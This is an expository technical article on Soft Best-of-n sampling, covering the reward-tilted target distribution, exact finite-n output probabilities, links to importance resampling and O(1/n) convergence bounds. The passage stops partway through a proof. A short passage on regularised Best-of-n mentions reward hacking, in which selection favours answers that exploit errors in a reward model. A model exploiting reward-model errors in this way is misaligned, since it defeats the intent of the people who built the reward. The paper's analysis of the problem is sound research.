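# Soft Best-of-n sampling and its convergence to the reward-tilted distribution

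## The reference model, the reward and the target distribution

Soft Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model generates several candidate answers to the same prompt, a scoring function rates each one, and the method picks one at random using softmax weights that favour high scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced the method under that name as a generalisation of the older Best-of-n procedure, which always returns the top-scoring candidate. As the number of candidates n grows, the distribution of the returned answer approaches a known distribution, which is the exact solution of an optimisation problem that researchers otherwise try to solve by training the model.

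### Answers, probabilities and scores

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) define their model this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Most of what follows uses only the probability of the whole answer. For a fixed prompt, let P(x) be the probability that the model produces the complete answer x. P is the reference model, meaning the unmodified model, and the candidates are independent draws from it.

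The reward r assigns a number to each complete answer. In practice, r is usually a second language model trained on human judgments. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts and fitted a reward to their choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used pairs of summaries, and its reward model scored only finished summaries. A learned reward approximates what people want, and its errors have consequences, but the mathematics of the target distribution takes r as given.

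### Why the reward alone is a poor objective

The distribution with the highest expected reward puts all of its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on the few that tie for first place. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make this point in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They call it "distribution collapse" and cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising a reward made the output less fluent and less varied.

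Korbak and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even with a perfect reward, because nobody wants a model that can produce only one text. They consider the objection that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may well want only the best one. They reply that a full distribution lets the user measure the model's uncertainty, and that the most probable output is often poor. The second point bears on the objection only indirectly, because it concerns the most probable output, not the highest-scoring one.

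A more practical reason for staying near P is that a reward model is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues penalised departures from the original model partly to keep the output within that range and partly to prevent collapse. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty was also part of the task. They asked people to judge only style, and relied on closeness to the original model to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they let the model move further away in an experiment with a known sentiment reward, the reward rose and the samples became less natural.

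### Three measures of distance

Three definitions of "near" will be useful. To illustrate them, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a and b. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and another distribution, Q, assigns probability 0.75 to a and 0.25 to b.

The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the expected log ratio of two distributions, with the expectation under the first:

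KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) )

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. Here KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5 = 0.131 nats. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the arguments can change its value, and in this example KL(P ‖ Q) is 0.144 nats.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it equals half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)|. In the example it is ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

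The chi-square divergence is Σ Q(x)²/P(x) − 1. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. In the example it is 0.5625/0.5 + 0.0625/0.5 − 1 = 0.25, which equals the total variation distance only by coincidence. In general, the chi-square divergence is much more sensitive to answers that are rare under P. For example, an answer with probability 0.0001 under P and 0.01 under Q changes in probability by less than 0.01 and adds only 0.046 to the KL divergence, but it adds 1 to the sum in the chi-square divergence.

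### The KL-regularised problem and its solution

With a measure of distance in hand, the trade-off becomes an optimisation problem. Among all distributions Q over answers, find the one that maximises

E_Q[r(X)] − λ KL(Q ‖ P)

The first term is the expected reward when answers come from Q. The second subtracts λ times the divergence of Q from the reference model, measured in nats, where λ > 0 is the temperature. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as the standard objective for fine-tuning language models on human feedback. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* starts from a closely related problem, maximising the expected reward subject to a cap on the divergence. In that version, λ is the Lagrange multiplier for the cap.

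The problem has an explicit solution. Define

Z = Σ P(x) e^(r(x)/λ)

P*(x) = P(x) e^(r(x)/λ) / Z

Z is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities P*(x) add up to 1. P* is the tilted target: the reference distribution, reweighted by the exponential of the reward. To see that it solves the problem, write r(x) as λ log e^(r(x)/λ) and merge the two terms of the objective under one sum:

E_Q[r(X)] − λ KL(Q ‖ P) = −λ Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / (P(x) e^(r(x)/λ)) )

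By the definition of P*, the denominator P(x) e^(r(x)/λ) is the same as Z · P*(x). Making that substitution and pulling out the constant gives

E_Q[r(X)] − λ KL(Q ‖ P) = −λ KL(Q ‖ P*) + λ log Z

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never positive, and it is zero only when Q equals P*. The tilted target is therefore the unique maximiser, and the maximum is λ log Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this short proof, and Rafailov and colleagues reach the same result in a few more steps. The argument needs Z to be finite. Dymetman (2026) notes in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that this is automatic when the set of answers is finite or the reward has an upper limit.

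The result is much older than language models. Dymetman traces the same exponential form through statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and through control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. He remarks that researchers working on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Now return to the two answers. Let a have reward 1 and b reward 0, and choose λ so that e^(1/λ) = 3, which makes λ about 0.91. The unnormalised weights are 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for a and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for b. Their sum is Z = 2, so the target gives the two answers probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. This is the distribution Q from the distance calculations, and the KL divergence from target to reference is thus 0.131 nats. The objective takes these values:

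| Distribution | Probability of a | Expected reward | KL from P (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tilted target | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.631 |
| Always a | 1 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.369 |

At this temperature, always returning the better answer does worse than sampling from the reference model P unchanged. A smaller λ would change the ranking because it would penalize divergence from P less. As λ approaches zero, the target distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, and as λ approaches infinity, the target approaches P.

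The identity also implies that any distribution Q falls short of the maximum by exactly λ KL(Q ‖ P*), where the approximation Q comes first and the target P* second. The main convergence theorem in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the divergence with the target first. The two orders can give different values, so a bound on one is not automatically a bound on the other.

Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the target distribution, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and Z and cancels. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for any shift that depends only on the prompt. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant has the same effect as dividing λ by that constant, so a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalizing their reward to mean 0 and variance 1.

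Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayes' rule. P is the prior distribution over answers, e^(r(x)/λ) is the evidence that the reward supplies about each answer, and P* is the posterior. They value this reading because it separates choosing a target from approximating it, either of which can be done badly. Fine-tuning approximates P* by changing the model's parameters, while sampling methods such as Soft Best-of-n leave the parameters unchanged and work on the model's outputs.

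### The density ratio

Much of the later analysis uses a single function, the ratio of the target to the reference:

W(x) = P*(x) / P(x) = e^(r(x)/λ) / Z

W(x) is the factor by which the target raises or lowers the probability of x. In the example W(a) = 1.5 and W(b) = 0.5. Its mean under the reference model is always 1, because

E_P[W(X)] = Σ P(x) · P*(x)/P(x) = Σ P*(x) = 1

so whatever probability the target adds to some answers it must remove from others. All three distances between the target and the reference model are averages of simple functions of W under P:

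| Distance between P* and P | As an average under P | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, KL(P* ‖ P) | E_P[W log W] | 0.131 nats |
| Total variation distance | ½ E_P\|W − 1\| | 0.25 |
| Chi-square divergence, V | E_P[(W − 1)²] | 0.25 |

The last row shows that V is the variance of W. Since W is e^(r/λ) divided by its mean, V is also the squared coefficient of variation of e^(r/λ) (its variance over its squared mean). In the example, e^(r/λ) is 3 or 1 with equal probability, so it has mean 2 and variance 1, and V = 1/4. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses the coefficient of variation, while Aminian and colleagues use 1 + V and call it coverage. When coverage is large, the target puts much of its probability on answers that the reference model seldom produces.

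### Why the target is hard to sample

The numerator of P*(x) is easy to compute for any one answer, because it requires only P(x) from the model and r(x) from the reward model. Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer. The model that Ziegler and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some of their tasks called for continuations of 24 tokens, which allows about 7 × 10^112 different answers. Rafailov and colleagues note that Z takes a lot of computation to estimate even with a learned reward.

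Generating from P* one token at a time does not avoid the sum either. The correct probability for the next token depends on the average of e^(r/λ) over all the ways the answer might continue, so every step requires a sum of the same kind. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* notes that one can still draw answers from P and evaluate r on each.

Rejection sampling, a classical method that *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes in an appendix, turns such draws into exact samples from P*. It requires a number M that W never exceeds. It accepts each draw x with probability W(x)/M and discards it otherwise. If the highest possible reward is known, Z cancels out of the acceptance rule. In the two-answer example, M can be 1.5. The method then always accepts a and accepts b one time in three, which reproduces the proportions 0.75 and 0.25.

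The method needs M draws on average for each acceptance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ = 0.1 and high-scoring answers are very rare, M can approach e^10, or about 22,000. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* identifies the low acceptance rate as the method's main weakness, especially for high-dimensional data, where the density ratio often grows exponentially with the dimension.

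### Best-of-n

A simple alternative, best-of-n, fixes the number of draws in advance. It draws n candidates independently from P and returns the one with the highest reward. This doesn't require training the model further or knowing Z. *WebGPT* (2021) applied it to a question-answering system that browses the web, with 4, 16 or 64 answers per question. Like many papers, it called the procedure "rejection sampling", although the accept-or-discard method above is a different algorithm with a different output.

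In the two-answer example, Best-of-n returns b only if all n candidates are b, so it returns a with probability 1 − (1/2)^n. This probability is 0.75 with two candidates, which happens to match the target, 0.94 with four, and 0.999 with ten. Best-of-n has no temperature, so the number of candidates determines both how much computation it needs and how strongly it favours high rewards. With more than two candidates, it therefore returns a more often than the target distribution does, and the probability of a approaches 1 as n grows.

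## How Soft Best-of-n selects one candidate

Soft Best-of-n separates the two roles that n plays in Best-of-n: n still sets the cost, but the temperature λ controls how strongly high rewards count. Verdun, Oesterling, Lakkaraju and Calmon define it in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* as three steps:

1. Draw n candidates X_1, …, X_n independently from the reference model P.
2. Compute the reward of each candidate, then choose an index I at random, giving candidate i the probability e^(r(X_i)/λ) / Σ_j e^(r(X_j)/λ).
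3. Return the candidate X_I.

Soft Best-of-n differs from Best-of-n only in step 2, where Best-of-n takes the index with the highest reward. The sum in the denominator has n terms, one per candidate, so the probabilities can be computed without the normalising constant Z. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by Z would turn each e^(r/λ) into the density ratio W and leave the probabilities unchanged. The method therefore selects each candidate with probability proportional to its W, without computing W.

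Suppose the model has produced four candidates with rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The selection probabilities at two temperatures are:

| Reward | e^(r/λ) at λ = 0.5 | Probability | e^(r/λ) at λ = 0.1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.446 | 8,103 | 0.875 |
| 0.7 | 4.06 | 0.299 | 1,097 | 0.118 |
| 0.4 | 2.23 | 0.164 | 54.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.090 | 2.72 | 0.0003 |

The expected reward of the selected candidate is 0.686 at λ = 0.5 and 0.873 at λ = 0.1, compared with 0.525 for uniform selection and 0.9 for Best-of-n. For a given λ, the odds of selecting one candidate over another depend only on the gap between their rewards. With a gap of 0.2, the higher-reward candidate is 1.5 times as likely to be selected as the other at λ = 0.5, and 7.4 times as likely at λ = 0.1.

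The target distribution depends on the probabilities P(x), but step 2 does not use them. They still affect the selection, because an answer that the model produces often tends to appear several times among the candidates, and each copy has its own weight.

### The exact output distribution

The probabilities in the table apply to one set of candidates. The finite-n distribution P_n averages over all the sets the model might have produced, and its exact formula follows from a symmetry argument.

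The method returns x if some candidate equals x and step 2 selects that candidate. This can happen at any of the n positions, and only one position is selected, so the n probabilities add up without double counting. The candidates are interchangeable, so all n probabilities are equal:

P_n(x) = n · Pr(X_1 = x) · Pr(I = 1 | X_1 = x)

The first probability is P(x). The second depends on the other n − 1 candidates, so it is an average over them. Write W_2, …, W_n for their density ratios, which are independent copies of W(X) with X drawn from P. Then

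P_n(x) = n P(x) · E[ W(x) / (W(x) + W_2 + … + W_n) ]

and since P(x) W(x) = P*(x),

P_n(x) = P*(x) · E[ n / (W(x) + W_2 + … + W_n) ]

The output probability is the target probability times a correction factor. Each density ratio has mean 1 under P, so for large n the denominator is usually close to n and the factor is close to 1. Verdun and colleagues prove the formula in terms of e^(r/λ). Lamberti, Petetin and colleagues had already proved it for general target and sampling distributions in *Independent Resampling Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2016), a paper on tracking hidden states from noisy observations.

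In the two-answer example from the previous section, W(a) = 1.5 and W(b) = 0.5. With n = 2, the other candidate is equally likely to be a or b. The factor for a is therefore ½(2/3 + 2/2) = 0.833, and the factor for b is ½(2/2 + 2/1) = 1.5. Multiplying these factors by the target probabilities gives P_2(a) = 0.75 × 0.833 = 0.625 and P_2(b) = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375.

Counting cases gives the same result. A quarter of the time both candidates are a, and the method returns a. Half the time there is one of each, and it returns a with probability 3/4. In the remaining quarter both are b, and no selection rule can return a. The total is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625. The same count for larger n gives:

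| n | Probability of a, Soft Best-of-n | Probability of a, Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.748 | 1.000 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 1 |

Soft Best-of-n approaches the target value of 0.75 from below, while Best-of-n overshoots it.

### The limits in n and λ

When n = 1, the only candidate is selected, so the output is a draw from P. The formula gives the same result, because the factor is then 1/W(x) and P*(x)/W(x) = P(x).

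As λ approaches infinity with n fixed, the weights become equal and step 2 picks a candidate uniformly. The output is again a draw from P, so generating more candidates doesn't change its distribution.

As λ approaches zero with n fixed, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring candidate and the method becomes Best-of-n. If several candidates tie for the highest score, they split the probability equally, as *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves for the same softmax weights on a finite set of samples.

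As n approaches infinity with λ fixed, P_n converges to the tilted target. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, give a short proof. For a given set of candidates, the probability of returning x is a ratio of two averages:

[ (1/n) Σ W(X_i) · 1{X_i = x} ] / [ (1/n) Σ W(X_i) ]

Here 1{X_i = x} equals 1 if candidate i is x and 0 otherwise. By the law of large numbers, the numerator converges to P(x)W(x) = P*(x) and the denominator to 1. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so its expectation, P_n(x), also converges to P*(x). The proof requires only that Z is finite. The rate of convergence needs a separate argument.

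The order of the last two limits matters because they lead to different distributions. In the two-answer example, raising n with λ fixed at 0.91 brings the probability of a to 0.75, while lowering λ with n fixed at 10 brings it to 0.999. Lowering λ to zero first gives Best-of-n, and raising n afterwards moves the output towards the top-scoring answer rather than towards the target for any positive λ.

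The two routes lead to the same distribution if both limits are taken and the set of answers is finite. Aminian and colleagues show the connections in a diagram, in which the tilted target concentrates on the top-scoring answers as λ approaches zero. With a finite number of candidates, however, the output can be far from that endpoint. The fraction inside the expectation for P_n is at most 1, so n candidates can raise the probability of an answer at most n-fold, i.e. P_n(x) ≤ n P(x).

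Suppose the best answer has probability 0.001 under P. A set of 100 candidates contains it only 9.5% of the time, so Soft Best-of-n can't return it more often than that at any temperature. But the target distribution for a very small λ gives it a probability close to 1. Verdun and colleagues likewise note that approximating such a target takes more than 1/P(x) candidates, where x is the best answer.

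### Why the expected reward stays below the target's

Soft Best-of-n under-produces answers with a high density ratio. Such an answer adds a large weight to the total whenever it is a candidate, which reduces its own share. In the correction factor, W(x) appears only in the denominator, so the factor falls as W(x) rises. In the two-answer example with n = 10, the factor is 0.973 for a and 1.081 for b.

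Phan and colleagues prove this monotonicity as a step towards a bound on the distance from the reference model. It also settles the direction of the error in reward. Write F(x) for the factor. The probabilities P_n(x) = P*(x)F(x) add up to 1, so F has mean 1 under the target. Unless all rewards are equal, F must therefore be above 1 for low rewards and below 1 for high rewards, with a crossing point at some reward c. Then

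E_{P_n}[r] − E_{P*}[r] = Σ P*(x) (F(x) − 1) (r(x) − c)

Subtracting c from the reward does not change the sum, because the terms P*(x)(F(x) − 1) add up to zero. F(x) − 1 is at most zero when r(x) is above c and at least zero when r(x) is below c, so no term P*(x)(F(x) − 1)(r(x) − c) is positive. The expected reward under Soft Best-of-n therefore never exceeds the expected reward under the target.

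A similar argument gives a lower bound on the expected reward. The ratio P_n(x)/P(x) rises with W(x), so the method shifts probability from low-reward answers to high-reward ones, and its expected reward is never below that of the reference model P. Together with the upper bound, this means that for every n the expected reward lies between its values under P and P*.

Both comparisons use the reward that the method selects on, and the second uses the target at the same λ. Best-of-n can exceed a particular target's expected reward. In the two-answer example with n = 4, its expected reward is 0.938, while the target's is 0.75. Soft Best-of-n can also exceed the original target's expected reward at a smaller λ, but the smaller λ defines a new target whose expected reward is at least as high.

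*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* limits the size of the shortfall. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

( E_{P*}[r] − E_{P_n}[r] ) / E_{P*}[r] ≤ M / (M + n), where M = e^(1/λ)/Z − 1

If some answer has reward 1, M is the largest density ratio minus 1. The proof bounds the correction factor F(x) from below using Jensen's inequality (the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average). Since W_2, …, W_n each have mean 1, F(x) is at least n/(W(x) + n − 1). The relative loss on an answer is then at most (W(x) − 1)/(W(x) − 1 + n), which is largest where W is largest.

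In the two-answer example, M is 0.5. With two candidates, the bound on the relative shortfall is 20% and the actual shortfall is 16.7%. With ten, they are 4.8% and 2.7%. The bound is much less informative at low temperatures. With λ = 0.1 and very rare high-scoring answers, M can approach 22,000, and the bound would still be close to 100% with a few hundred candidates. Verdun and colleagues bound only how far the reward can fall below the target's. The reward also cannot exceed the target's, by the monotonicity argument.

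### An equivalent rule with random noise

Adding suitable noise to the scores turns Best-of-n into Soft Best-of-n. Draw independent numbers G_1, …, G_n from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which Pr(G ≤ g) = exp(−e^(−g)), and return the candidate with the highest value of

r(X_i)/λ + G_i

Aminian and colleagues give this as another motivation for the method, using the equivalent score r(X_i) + λG_i. The selection probabilities are exactly those of step 2. To see why, let E_i be an exponential random variable with mean 1. Then −log E_i has the standard Gumbel distribution, and the noisy score can be written as

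r(X_i)/λ + G_i = −log( E_i / e^(r(X_i)/λ) )

The candidate with the highest noisy score is therefore the one with the smallest value of E_i / e^(r(X_i)/λ). Given the candidates, these values are independent exponential random variables with rates e^(r(X_i)/λ). The probability that a particular value is the smallest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax probability.

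In this form, the temperature λ sets the size of the noise. Standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the noise here has a standard deviation of about 1.28λ in units of reward. In the example with four candidates, that is 0.64 at λ = 0.5 and 0.13 at λ = 0.1, while the two best candidates differ by 0.2. The lower temperature therefore usually preserves their order, while the higher one often reverses it. As λ approaches zero, the noise vanishes and the method becomes Best-of-n.

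The noisy form also lets a program score candidates as they arrive and keep only the one with the highest noisy score so far, without storing the others or computing the softmax denominator.

### Importance resampling

The procedure predates its use with language models. It starts from importance sampling, which estimates averages under a target distribution using draws from another distribution. Each draw is weighted by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. Elvira and Martino (2021), in *Advances in Importance Sampling*, date the method's first use to 1950, when physicists estimated the probability that nuclear particles would penetrate a shield. If the target is known only up to a constant factor, dividing the weights by their sum removes that factor. The weighted draws then approximate the target.

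Importance resampling adds a step that picks from the weighted draws at random, in proportion to their weights, to produce approximate samples from the target. *Convergence of adaptive mixtures of importance sampling schemes* (2007) credits this step to the statistician Donald Rubin, who published it in the 1980s as "sampling importance resampling". When P is the sampling distribution and P* is the target, the weights are proportional to e^(r/λ), and picking one draw is Soft Best-of-n. Phan and colleagues state this equivalence. The same method works with candidates from a draft model that takes less compute to run, but their weights need an extra correction.

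Someone who wants several answers to the same prompt can pick repeatedly from one set of candidates, which takes little compute. Each pick has the distribution P_n, but older work by Lamberti and colleagues shows that the picks depend on one another. If one candidate holds nearly all the weight, nearly every pick returns it. Generating a fresh set for each answer makes the picks independent but requires n new candidates each time. Lamberti and colleagues also show that averages over independent picks have the same mean as averages over picks from a shared set, but a lower variance.

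The effective sample size, a standard diagnostic, also applies here. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared selection probabilities, and it ranges from 1, when one candidate is certain to be selected, to n, when all are equally likely. For the four candidates above, it is 3.1 at λ = 0.5 and 1.3 at λ = 0.1. Elvira and Martino warn that a low value indicates a problem but a high value does not guarantee a good approximation. With Soft Best-of-n, for example, the selection probabilities can be nearly equal because the rare high-reward answers never appeared among the candidates.

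Verdun and colleagues cite earlier work on exponential tilting and importance sampling, but not Rubin. The sampling procedure, the exact formula for P_n and a 1/n rate for the bias all predate their paper. *Deep Importance Sampling based on Regression for Model Inversion and Emulation* (2020) attributes the rate to a textbook, and *Uniform Race* (2026) later derives the leading term of the bias. The contribution of Verdun and colleagues was to present the procedure as a generalisation of Best-of-n with an adjustable temperature, and to give explicit bounds at finite n on the KL divergence from the target and on the loss of reward.

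### Earlier softened and regularised variants

Other researchers had already softened Best-of-n or related selection rules for language models. Aminian and colleagues trace the empirical version to ARGS-stochastic, a 2024 method by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li that samples each token from the top-ranked candidates. Soft Best-of-n instead selects once, among complete answers, so the results for P_n do not carry over directly to the text that ARGS-stochastic produces.

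Jinnai, Morimura, Ariu and Abe proposed regularised Best-of-n in 2024 to mitigate reward hacking, in which selection favours answers that exploit errors in the reward model. Verdun and colleagues instead aimed to approximate a specified target distribution and measure the remaining error. Aminian and colleagues write that the regularised method can be represented as Soft Best-of-n.

The optimisation problem from the previous section shows how regularisation and softmax selection are connected. Take a fixed set of n candidates and look for selection probabilities q_1, …, q_n that maximise

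Σ q_i r(X_i) − λ KL(q ‖ uniform)

This is the KL-regularised problem again, with the n candidates in place of all possible answers and the uniform distribution in place of P. Its solution is the softmax in step 2. Soft Best-of-n therefore solves the problem exactly on the candidates it has, and the error in P_n arises because those candidates are only a random sample from P. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) also derives the softmax from a constrained optimisation problem. It credits the soft form to both Verdun and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Ichihara and colleagues.

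## The O(1/n) bound on the distance to the target

The law of large numbers shows that P_n converges to the tilted target but gives no rate. Verdun and colleagues supply one in their first theorem. For every λ > 0 and every n ≥ 1,

KL(P* ‖ P_n) ≤ log(1 + V/n)

where V is the chi-square divergence between the target and the reference model. Since log(1 + t) is at most t, the bound is never more than V/n, so ten times as many candidates reduce V/n to a tenth. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, restate the theorem with V written out as the variance of e^(r/λ) divided by its squared mean.

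### The proof

The proof applies Jensen's inequality twice to the exact formula for P_n. The first application is the one behind the reward bound in the previous section. It replaces the random denominator W(x) + W_2 + … + W_n with its mean, which gives

P_n(x) ≥ P*(x) · n / (W(x) + n − 1)

This lower bound holds for each answer separately. Substituting it into the definition of the KL divergence gives

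KL(P* ‖ P_n) = Σ P*(x) log( P*(x) / P_n(x) ) ≤ E_{P*}[ log( 1 + (W(X) − 1)/n ) ]

The second application moves the logarithm outside the average. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

E_{P*}[ log( 1 + (W − 1)/n ) ] ≤ log( 1 + (E_{P*}[W] − 1)/n )

The average of W under the target equals the average of W² under the reference model, which is 1 + V. The right-hand side is therefore log(1 + V/n), which completes the proof.

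### What each step loses

The two-answer example, in which W(a) = 1.5, W(b) = 0.5 and V = 0.25, shows the cost of each step. With n = 2, the exact output probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375, and the successive bounds are:

| Quantity at n = 2 | Nats |
|---|---|
| Exact KL(P* ‖ P_2) | 0.035 |
| After the first use of Jensen's inequality | 0.095 |
| After the second use | 0.118 |
| After replacing log(1 + t) with t | 0.125 |

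The first step replaces the random total of the other density ratios with its mean. The total varies from one set of candidates to the next, and a total below the mean raises the reciprocal by more than a total equally far above it lowers it, so the step underestimates the probability of every answer. In the example, the lower bounds are 0.600 for a and 0.333 for b, which add up to 0.933 instead of 1.

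For large n, the missing probability is about V/n, which is as large as the bound. The proof therefore doesn't show whether the true divergence shrinks like 1/n or faster. Verdun and colleagues claim that the rate is tight, which the next section tests.

The second step loses little when W − 1 is small compared with n for most answers that the target favours, because the logarithm is then nearly linear. It loses more when a few answers have very large density ratios. When n = 1, there are no other candidates, so the first step is exact and all the loss comes from the second. The theorem then reduces to KL(P* ‖ P) ≤ log(1 + V), a general inequality that Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) also use in *Importance Sampling* to relate the two divergences.

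### When V is finite

The proof puts no upper limit on the reward. It needs only a finite V, which any bounded reward guarantees.

An unbounded reward can make V infinite even when the target exists. Suppose the rewards of answers drawn from P are exponentially distributed with mean 1. Then Z is finite for every λ above 1, but V is finite only for λ above 2, where it equals 1/(λ(λ − 2)). V is 0.33 at λ = 3 and 4.8 at λ = 2.1. For λ between 1 and 2, the theorem gives no information.

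Soft Best-of-n still converges in that range, because the convergence proof by Phan and colleagues requires only a finite Z. The intermediate expression in the proof above also gives convergence in KL divergence if KL(P* ‖ P) is finite. When W is at least 1, log(1 + (W − 1)/n) is at most log W, whose average under the target is finite under this condition. The dominated convergence theorem then shows that KL(P* ‖ P_n) goes to zero, although without the rate that a finite V provides.

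### The bound for rewards between 0 and 1

V depends on how the rewards are distributed under the reference model, which a user may not know. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues replace V with a number that depends only on λ:

KL(P* ‖ P_n) ≤ sinh²(1/(2λ)) / n

Here sinh is the hyperbolic sine, sinh(t) = (e^t − e^(−t))/2. To derive the bound, write Y = e^(r/λ) and c = e^(1/λ), so that Y lies between 1 and c, and let μ be the mean of Y. The product (c − Y)(Y − 1) is never negative. Taking its average and rearranging gives the Bhatia–Davis inequality:

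Var(Y) ≤ (c − μ)(μ − 1)

Dividing by μ² gives an upper bound on V. This bound is largest at μ = 2c/(c + 1), where it equals (c − 1)²/(4c) = sinh²(1/(2λ)).

The worst case is a reward that takes only the values 0 and 1, with a fraction 1/(c + 1) of the model's answers scoring 1. The target gives half its probability to the answers that score 1 and half to the rest. At low temperatures, answers that score 1 are extremely rare under P, which explains why the number of candidates needed grows so quickly as λ falls.

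The table shows how many candidates the bound requires for a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. For comparison, the last column applies V/n to a reward spread evenly between 0 and 1 under P. For this reward, V = coth(1/(2λ))/(2λ) − 1, where coth is the hyperbolic cotangent.

| λ | Share of answers with reward 1 in the worst case | n required in the worst case | n required for evenly spread rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
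| 1 | 1 in 3.7 | 27 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 8.4 | 138 | 31 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 149 | 3,660 | 153 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 22,000 | 550,000 | 400 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 490 million | 1.2 × 10^10 | 900 |

At λ = 0.1, the two requirements differ by a factor of more than 1,000. The sinh bound covers every reward function with values between 0 and 1, so it must allow for good answers that the model almost never produces. A user who can estimate V from a sample of scored answers may find that far fewer candidates are enough, though the estimate is unreliable if the sample contains none of the rare high-reward answers.

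Both columns list values of n that the theorem shows are sufficient, but the true divergence may reach 0.01 at a smaller n. Simplifying log(1 + V/n) to V/n also loosens the bound when n is small. With λ = 0.1 and n = 100, the sinh bound is 55 nats, whereas the logarithmic form with the same worst-case V gives 4.0. A separate problem is that V can grow exponentially with sequence length.

### The lowest temperature for a given n

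A user with a fixed budget may prefer to ask how small λ can be. Corollary 1 of Verdun and colleagues answers this for rewards between 0 and 1. To guarantee KL(P* ‖ P_n) ≤ ε, it is enough that

λ ≥ 1 / log(1 + 4nε)

A short proof expands the square in the sinh bound:

(c − 1)²/(4c) = (c − 2 + 1/c)/4 ≤ (c − 1)/4

The inequality holds because 1/c is at most 1. The divergence is therefore at most ε whenever c − 1 ≤ 4nε. Substituting c = e^(1/λ) and taking logarithms gives the condition on λ.

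Because n appears inside a logarithm, adding candidates lowers the minimum permitted temperature λ only slowly. With ε = 0.25, the condition is λ ≥ 1/log(1 + n). The minimum is 0.217 for 100 candidates and 0.109 for 10,000, so squaring n roughly halves it. With a stricter ε = 0.01, the minimum falls from 0.62 to 0.17 over the same range. This drop is larger because 4nε is only 4 when n = 100. Squaring n again, to 100 million candidates, lowers the minimum only to 0.066.

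### The shortfall in reward

The reward bound from the previous section is Theorem 3 of Verdun and colleagues. The first Jensen step limits the relative loss of probability on each answer to M/(M + n), where M is the largest possible value of W − 1 and W is the density ratio. Because rewards are not negative, the same limit applies to the relative shortfall in expected reward, which therefore falls at the rate 1/n when M is finite. V is the average of W − 1 under the target, so it is never larger than M. For evenly spread rewards at λ = 0.1, M is about 9 and V about 4. With 100 candidates, Soft Best-of-n then loses at most 8.3% of the target's expected reward.

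### Why the route through total variation is slower

One might try to derive a reward guarantee from the KL theorem instead. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two distributions cannot differ in expected reward by more than their total variation distance. Combining these facts with the theorem gives

E_{P*}[r] − E_{P_n}[r] ≤ √( V/(2n) )

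This bound falls only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many candidates. In the two-answer example with n = 1,000, it is 0.011, while Theorem 3 gives 0.0004.

The loss comes from Pinsker's inequality. Two distributions at a small total variation distance d can have a KL divergence as small as about 2d², so an O(1/n) bound on the KL divergence alone can't rule out a total variation distance of order 1/√n.

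A direct calculation rules out that possibility when V is finite. The total variation distance is the sum of P*(x) − P_n(x) over the answers for which this difference is positive. By the first Jensen step, the difference is at most P*(x) max(W(x) − 1, 0)/n. Since max(W − 1, 0) is never more than W, whose average under the target is 1 + V,

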